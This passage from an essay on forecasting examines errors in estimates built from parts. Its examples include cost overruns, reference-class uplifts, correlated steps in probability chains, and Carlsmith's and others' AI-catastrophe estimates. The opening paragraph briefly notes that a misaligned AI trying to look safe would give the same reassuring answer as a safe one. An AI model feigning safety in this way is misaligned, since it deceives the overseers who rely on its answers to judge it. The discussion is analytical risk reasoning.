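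Some of his evidence comes from language models. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused and explained why. This is good evidence that such a model understands what people would want, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when it could act, because a misaligned AI trying to look safe would give the same answer.

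As Thorstad points out, the leading arguments for both premise 3 and premise 4 rely on instrumental convergence. That makes it a shared cause of the kind Carlsmith wanted to bring into the open. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the strong claim is true, and that premise 3 has a 60% chance if it is and 20% if it isn't. Premise 3 then has a 40% chance overall, which is Carlsmith's figure. If premise 3 does come true, the chance that the strong claim is true rises to 75%. Now let premise 4 have an 80% chance if the strong claim is true and 20% otherwise. Its conditional probability is

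0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

which is also Carlsmith's figure. Someone who forgot to update after premise 3 would have answered 50%. These inputs are invented, but they show that Carlsmith's figures are compatible with conditioning properly on a strong shared cause.

The risk estimate depends heavily on Thorstad's question. With the other four premises unchanged, it is 9.5% if the strong claim is true and 0.8% if it is false.

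## Ways to correct an estimate built from parts

Each correction fixes a particular error, so an estimator first has to work out which error is likely. For example, making instrumental convergence a separate premise corrects an estimate that ignored a shared cause. It doesn't correct one that left out a route to the outcome, or a painter's estimate that left out the trip to the shop. Corrections for sums have far more evidence behind them than corrections for products, because thousands of finished projects have a recorded cost, while hardly anyone has checked chains of probabilities against outcomes.

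### Finding the missing work

Jørgensen's review assesses twelve practices for expert estimation. Five deal directly with the errors in an estimate built from parts: using a checklist, consulting records of past work, criticising one's own estimate, estimating the whole both directly and from its parts, independently, and stating how uncertain the result is. The other seven are more general, such as avoiding pressure from managers, choosing people with good estimating records and training them. The review reports some support for all twelve, although much of it comes from medicine, business forecasting and psychology.

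Checklists can remind estimators of tasks they would otherwise forget. In a 1988 study of X-ray reading, a checklist brought general radiologists up to the level of specialists in mammography. Jørgensen writes that many software organisations count checklists among their most useful estimation tools, but he found no study of how they affect the accuracy of software estimates.

Self-criticism seems to have a smaller effect. Jørgensen asked 13 software professionals to estimate the work for a system that lets hospital nurses swap shifts, then to list reasons why their estimates could be wrong. After listing an average of 4.3 reasons, nine people raised their estimates and four lowered them, for an average increase of only 10%. Nobody built the system, so it isn't clear whether the new estimates were more accurate. A 10% increase would cover only a small part of the overruns that surveys of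 software projects report.

No list is complete, so a planner can also add an allowance for unlisted work. Suppose a company's last five projects took 4,000 hours, of which 600 went on tasks that weren't in the original plans. Unlisted work was then 15% of the actual total. If the listed tasks in a new project come to 850 hours, the corrected estimate is

850 / (1 − 0.15) = 1,000 hours

Adding 15% to 850 would give only 978. The allowance also works only if the estimates for the listed tasks are right. If those tasks usually run over their estimates too, the company needs a second correction, which it can work out from the same records.

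The evidence for using records is mostly indirect. Lederer and Prasad's survey linked cost overruns to reliance on personal memory. In an experiment with students, estimates were most accurate when people picked the most similar past project and a simple formula adjusted for its size, because people were good at picking the project but poor at making the adjustment. Telling estimators how far off their last estimates were doesn't seem to make their next ones more accurate, though it does help them judge how uncertain those estimates are.

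### Simulating the total

If a planner adds the most likely duration of each task, the total will usually be too low even when no task is missing. A simulation like the one GAO ran for its unmanned aircraft corrects this. The simulation can also include a common factor that lengthens or shortens every task at once. In the ten-task lognormal example, including this factor raised the 90th percentile from 192 days to 248.

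The British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), its guidance on costing roads and railways, gives an example of a scheme with a basic estimate of £280,000. In a simulation, the scheme's cost has a median of £312,000 and a mean of £320,000, with only a 12% chance of staying within the basic estimate. The Department tells planners to use the mean when they compare a scheme's costs with its benefits.

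A simulation can't correct ranges that are too narrow. Jørgensen describes several industrial software projects in which the actual effort fell between the estimated minimum and maximum for fewer than half of the activities. He recommends that planners reverse the usual question by first setting the limits mechanically, for example at 50% and 200% of the most likely effort, and then estimating the chance that the actual effort will fall between them. In a test on software maintenance tasks, this brought people's stated confidence significantly closer to how often they were right.

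Results from large American transport projects also suggest that the inputs are the weak point. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 68 projects whose planners had used simulation to set budgets with a 70% chance of being enough. Only 53% stayed within budget. If each budget had really had a 70% chance of being enough and the projects were independent, a result that poor would occur well under 1% of the time.

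### Making two independent estimates

Jørgensen recommends estimating the total both directly and from its parts, because the two methods tend to go wrong in different ways. The estimators shouldn't see one figure before producing the other, because the first would act as an anchor. In one of his experiments, the price a customer expected strongly influenced professionals' estimates, even though the researchers had told them the customer knew nothing about realistic costs.

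If the two estimates are far apart, Jørgensen suggests collecting more information or bringing in another expert. Simply averaging them takes less work. Studies in many fields have found that combining estimates improves accuracy, but a study of 145 software maintenance tasks found no difference in accuracy between averages of two methods and experts' estimates alone.

Averaging a bottom-up estimate with a top-down one protects a planner who doesn't know which method will do worse, but it doesn't remove error that both methods share. In the estimates from Jørgensen's seven teams, averaging each bottom-up estimate for project A with each top-down one gives a mean error of 24%, about as good as the bottom-up estimates alone (23%) and much better than the top-down ones (45%). For project B, the same procedure gives 43%, halfway between the two methods' errors of 31% and 55%. Six of the seven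 estimates for B were too high, so averaging could cancel almost none of the error.

### Reference-class forecasting

The most thoroughly tested correction skips the search for individual errors. *Reference-class forecasting* uses the results of similar finished projects to adjust a new estimate by whatever amount past estimates turned out to be wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later applied it to infrastructure. Park describes three steps:

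1. Choose a reference class of past projects that is large enough to be informative but similar enough to be relevant.
2. Work out the distribution of their results, for example how far each one went over its estimated cost.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution and adjust its estimate accordingly.

The UK made the method mandatory for major projects in 2003. The Department for Transport's current guidance gives a standard percentage to add, called an *uplift*, for each type of project at three stages of planning.

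| Type of project | First outline | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Stations and other buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| IT | 69% | 50% | 42% |
| Rolling stock | 61% | 38% | 35% |
| Land and property | 33% | 14% | 0% |

A road with a basic cost of £100 million therefore goes into the first appraisal at £146 million. By the full business case, when planners know more about the road, the same basic cost would be raised to only £120 million.

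The uplifts come from *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020). The reference class for roads is 202 British projects. They overran the estimates in their full business cases by 20% on average, and one in five overran by more than 37%. The company had only 18 British rail projects and considers a class of fewer than 20 too small, so for rail it used 355 projects from around the world.

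These averages leave out the top and bottom 5% of results. The largest overruns are further from the average than the largest underruns, so the average over all projects would probably be higher.

The early-stage figures also look less reliable than the later ones. In every row except land, the uplift for the first outline is 26 or 27 percentage points higher than the uplift for the full business case. It would be strange for roads, tunnels and IT systems to behave so similarly, which suggests that most of the early figures came from a common adjustment rather than from separate records for each type of project.

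### How well reference classes work

Park compared 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 with an earlier Treasury study of 50 large public projects. The average overrun was 38% in the earlier study and 5% in the later projects. The method is meant to produce a more realistic budget, which can reduce the overrun without making the project cheaper. If a project estimated at £100 million ends up costing £138 million, the overrun is 38%, but if the planners raise the budget to £131 million at the start, the same project overruns by 5%.

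The results aren't directly comparable, though, because the earlier study covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads. Park also left out cancelled or unfinished projects, which probably include some of the worst.

A better test is whether the budgets were enough as often as the planners intended. The British budgets were supposed to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of the 39 projects stayed within them. With so few projects, that is compatible with a true rate of 50%. Individual projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the method corrected the average much better than it predicted the cost of any one project.

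Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found generally positive but mixed results for the method. In a study of 420 Turkish building projects, it gave the most accurate forecasts early on, while other statistical methods did better after the design stage. Iceland's road administration had little to gain from the method because its estimates were already fairly accurate. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that the method beat simulation for both cost and time, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

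That condition is hard to meet, because each added requirement for similarity leaves fewer cases in the class. A class of all roads has plenty of cases, but they vary enormously. If the class includes only two-lane roads that this contractor built through wet ground, there might be three.

Reference-class forecasting can fail on large projects too. In January 2009 the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace the country's railway signals, based on a reference-class forecast. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* reports that the project failed to meet its objectives, and argues that the people who produce such a forecast bring their own biases to it. One failure is weak evidence about how the method performs on average, but someone has to choose the reference class, and a promoter who wants a low estimate will look for a class that produces one.

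A uniform uplift also doesn't help anyone choose between similar projects, because adding 46% to the cost of every proposed road doesn't change which is cheapest. The *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), an independent review for the Department, concludes that uplifts have little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects. It also cites reports of planners using extremely outdated cost information.

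Better cost forecasts don't guarantee better decisions. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference-class forecasting would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs, and overall it would not have improved the economic results.

### Counting the same overrun twice

Combining corrections can count the same risks twice. Suppose a road has a basic cost of £100 million, and specific risks, such as bad ground or a late permit, add an expected £15 million. At the outline stage, the uplift based on past roads' overruns is 23%. Those overruns already include the cost of bad ground and late permits, so the uplift should be applied only to the basic cost, which gives £123 million. Applying it to £115 million would give £141 million.

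Oxford Global Projects therefore says that its uplifts apply only to the basic cost, before any allowance for risk is added. The Department for Transport advises planners to calculate the total with the uplift and with the risk allowance separately, but report only one of the two. A large gap between them can show that the planners have misunderstood the risks. The uplifted total should usually be higher, since it covers problems that nobody thought to list.

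An uplift has to be added to the same kind of estimate it was measured against. If a company has recorded how far its projects exceeded their risk-adjusted estimates, it should add that percentage to a risk-adjusted estimate. The painter's 14 hours needs no allowance for a trip to the shop, because the last room took 14 hours with the trip included. Lifland's adjustment to his AI forecast is harder to judge, because his model already had a row for unlisted gaps and there was no record to measure either allowance against.

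### Repairing a chain of probabilities

Corrections for products have no comparable record of results. They mostly follow from the chain rule, but it is uncertain whether people can carry them out.

To condition properly, an estimator can write down what would be true if the earlier steps had succeeded, and then give the next probability. For the café, the note might read, "The landlord signed in March and the council granted the licence in April, so my friend has the deposit and answers letters." The question about the builders then concerns that friend, who is probably more organised than the one the estimator first had in mind. This should help, but perhaps only partly, because in experiments by Zhao and by Aina and their colleagues, people who only imagined an event changed their minds less than people who saw it.

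Making the shared cause a premise of its own, as Carlsmith suggested, replaces some of that imagination with arithmetic. Suppose there is an even chance that the friend is well organised. Each of the café's three steps has a 90% chance if so and a 50% chance if not, which makes 70% for any step considered alone. The chance that all three succeed is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.43

compared with 34% from multiplying three separate 70% chances.

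In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) considers a model of AI catastrophe with several layers of protection, and argues that for someone with no reason to favour one answer over another, the risk is higher than it first appears because the layers may fail together. If four layers each have an even chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 6% if they are independent and 50% if one weakness would defeat them all.

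Merging steps tests whether the number of steps has affected the total. The café's lease and licence had probabilities of 80% and 70%, which multiply to 56%. The estimator could ask someone who hasn't seen those figures for the chance of getting both. If the answer is 65%, the total rises from 34% to 39%. The merged answer isn't necessarily better, since Fischhoff's participants greatly overestimated the chance that several things would all happen. Choosing between the two answers takes evidence about leases and licences. Carlsmith's total hardly changed when he merged six premises into three, but he already knew his first answer, which may have influenced the second.

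An estimate that covers only one way of reaching the outcome also needs a term for the others:

P(outcome) = P(chain succeeds) + P(chain fails) × P(outcome, given that the chain fails)

Past cases can help estimate the second term. If a quarter of similar cafés that opened on time did so by a route their owners hadn't planned, the chain covers only three quarters of the total probability, and the 34% estimate becomes 0.34/0.75, or about 45%. Double counting is possible here too, because some of those cafés may have opened in a second shop. An estimator who also adds the second shop as a separate route would then count it twice.

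### Checking both outcomes

Soares's proposal to break down survival as well as catastrophe works as a general check, because the probabilities of an outcome and its absence must add up to 100%.

Suppose another friend wants to open a bakery by 1 September. The lease has an 80% chance of being ready in time. If it is, the licence has a 50% chance of being ready in time, and if both are, the builders have a 50% chance of finishing in time. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of opening on time.

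Now the estimator lists what would have to happen for the bakery to stay shut. Something has to run seriously late (90%), the friend has to be unable to make up the lost time (80%), and it has to be impossible to open just the takeaway counter while the work continues (70%). Multiplying these gives a 50% chance of staying shut.

The two results add up to 70% instead of 100%, so at least one of the lists is incomplete or has wrong numbers, but the total doesn't show which. Scaling both results up to total 100% would give a 29% chance of opening. That would be right only if both estimates were too low by the same factor, and nothing in the example suggests that they are.

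Comparing the lists is more useful. According to the second one, the bakery can open in three ways:

- nothing runs seriously late (10%)
- something does, but the friend makes up the time (18%)
- only the counter opens (22%)

The first list left out the counter. Adding it raises the chance of opening from 20% to 42% and shrinks the gap to 8 points. Those 8 points remain because the chance of opening the whole shop is 28% in the second list and 20% in the first. The estimator can now ask the friend about that difference.

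If the two results had added up to more than 100%, at least one of them would have been too high. If they had added up to exactly 100%, both could still have been wrong, for example if one was 10 points too low and the other 10 points too high.

### Distributions instead of single probabilities

Some forecasters replace each probability in a chain with a range. Bates does this for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay published under the name Froolow. The headline estimate is about 1.6%, but Bates argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

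To see what the ranges change, suppose a chain has three steps, and the forecaster thinks the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the three uncertainties are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations.

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Probability of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |

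In half of the combinations, the chain has less than a 1% chance, but the mean over all eight is 12.5%, the same as the forecaster would get by using 50% for every step. The mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means, so replacing single numbers with independent ranges around the same means can't correct a mean that is too low.

Correlation between the steps, which comes from the shared cause described earlier, is the only part of this exercise that changes the mean forecast. If the three steps are equally likely to be all at 10% or all at 90%, the mean of their product is (0.1% + 72.9%)/2, or 36.5%.

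The mean is the relevant number for someone deciding whether to bet on a single event. If 800 events were spread evenly over the eight combinations, about 100 would happen, or 12.5%, and most of those would come from the one combination in which every step is likely. The low median shows that the danger is concentrated in a few possible situations and that finding out which one is real would be valuable, but it doesn't make the event less likely.

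Commenters on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, disputed which average to use. One alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For the eight combinations, this average corresponds to a probability of 3.2%, about a quarter of the ordinary mean. One commenter defended it as a good default, with some exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people. Another asked what could justify using it across possible worlds.

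The problem seems to be what the eight figures represent. If they are answers from eight people who disagree, there is more than one reasonable way to combine them. But if they describe one person's uncertainty, the rules of probability require the ordinary mean.

When ranges come from several people's answers, a simulation also needs to preserve the correlation between one person's answers to different steps. Drawing each step's probability from a different person mixes optimists with pessimists, which halved the combined figure for Carlsmith's reviewers. Picking one person in each run and using all of that person's answers avoids this.
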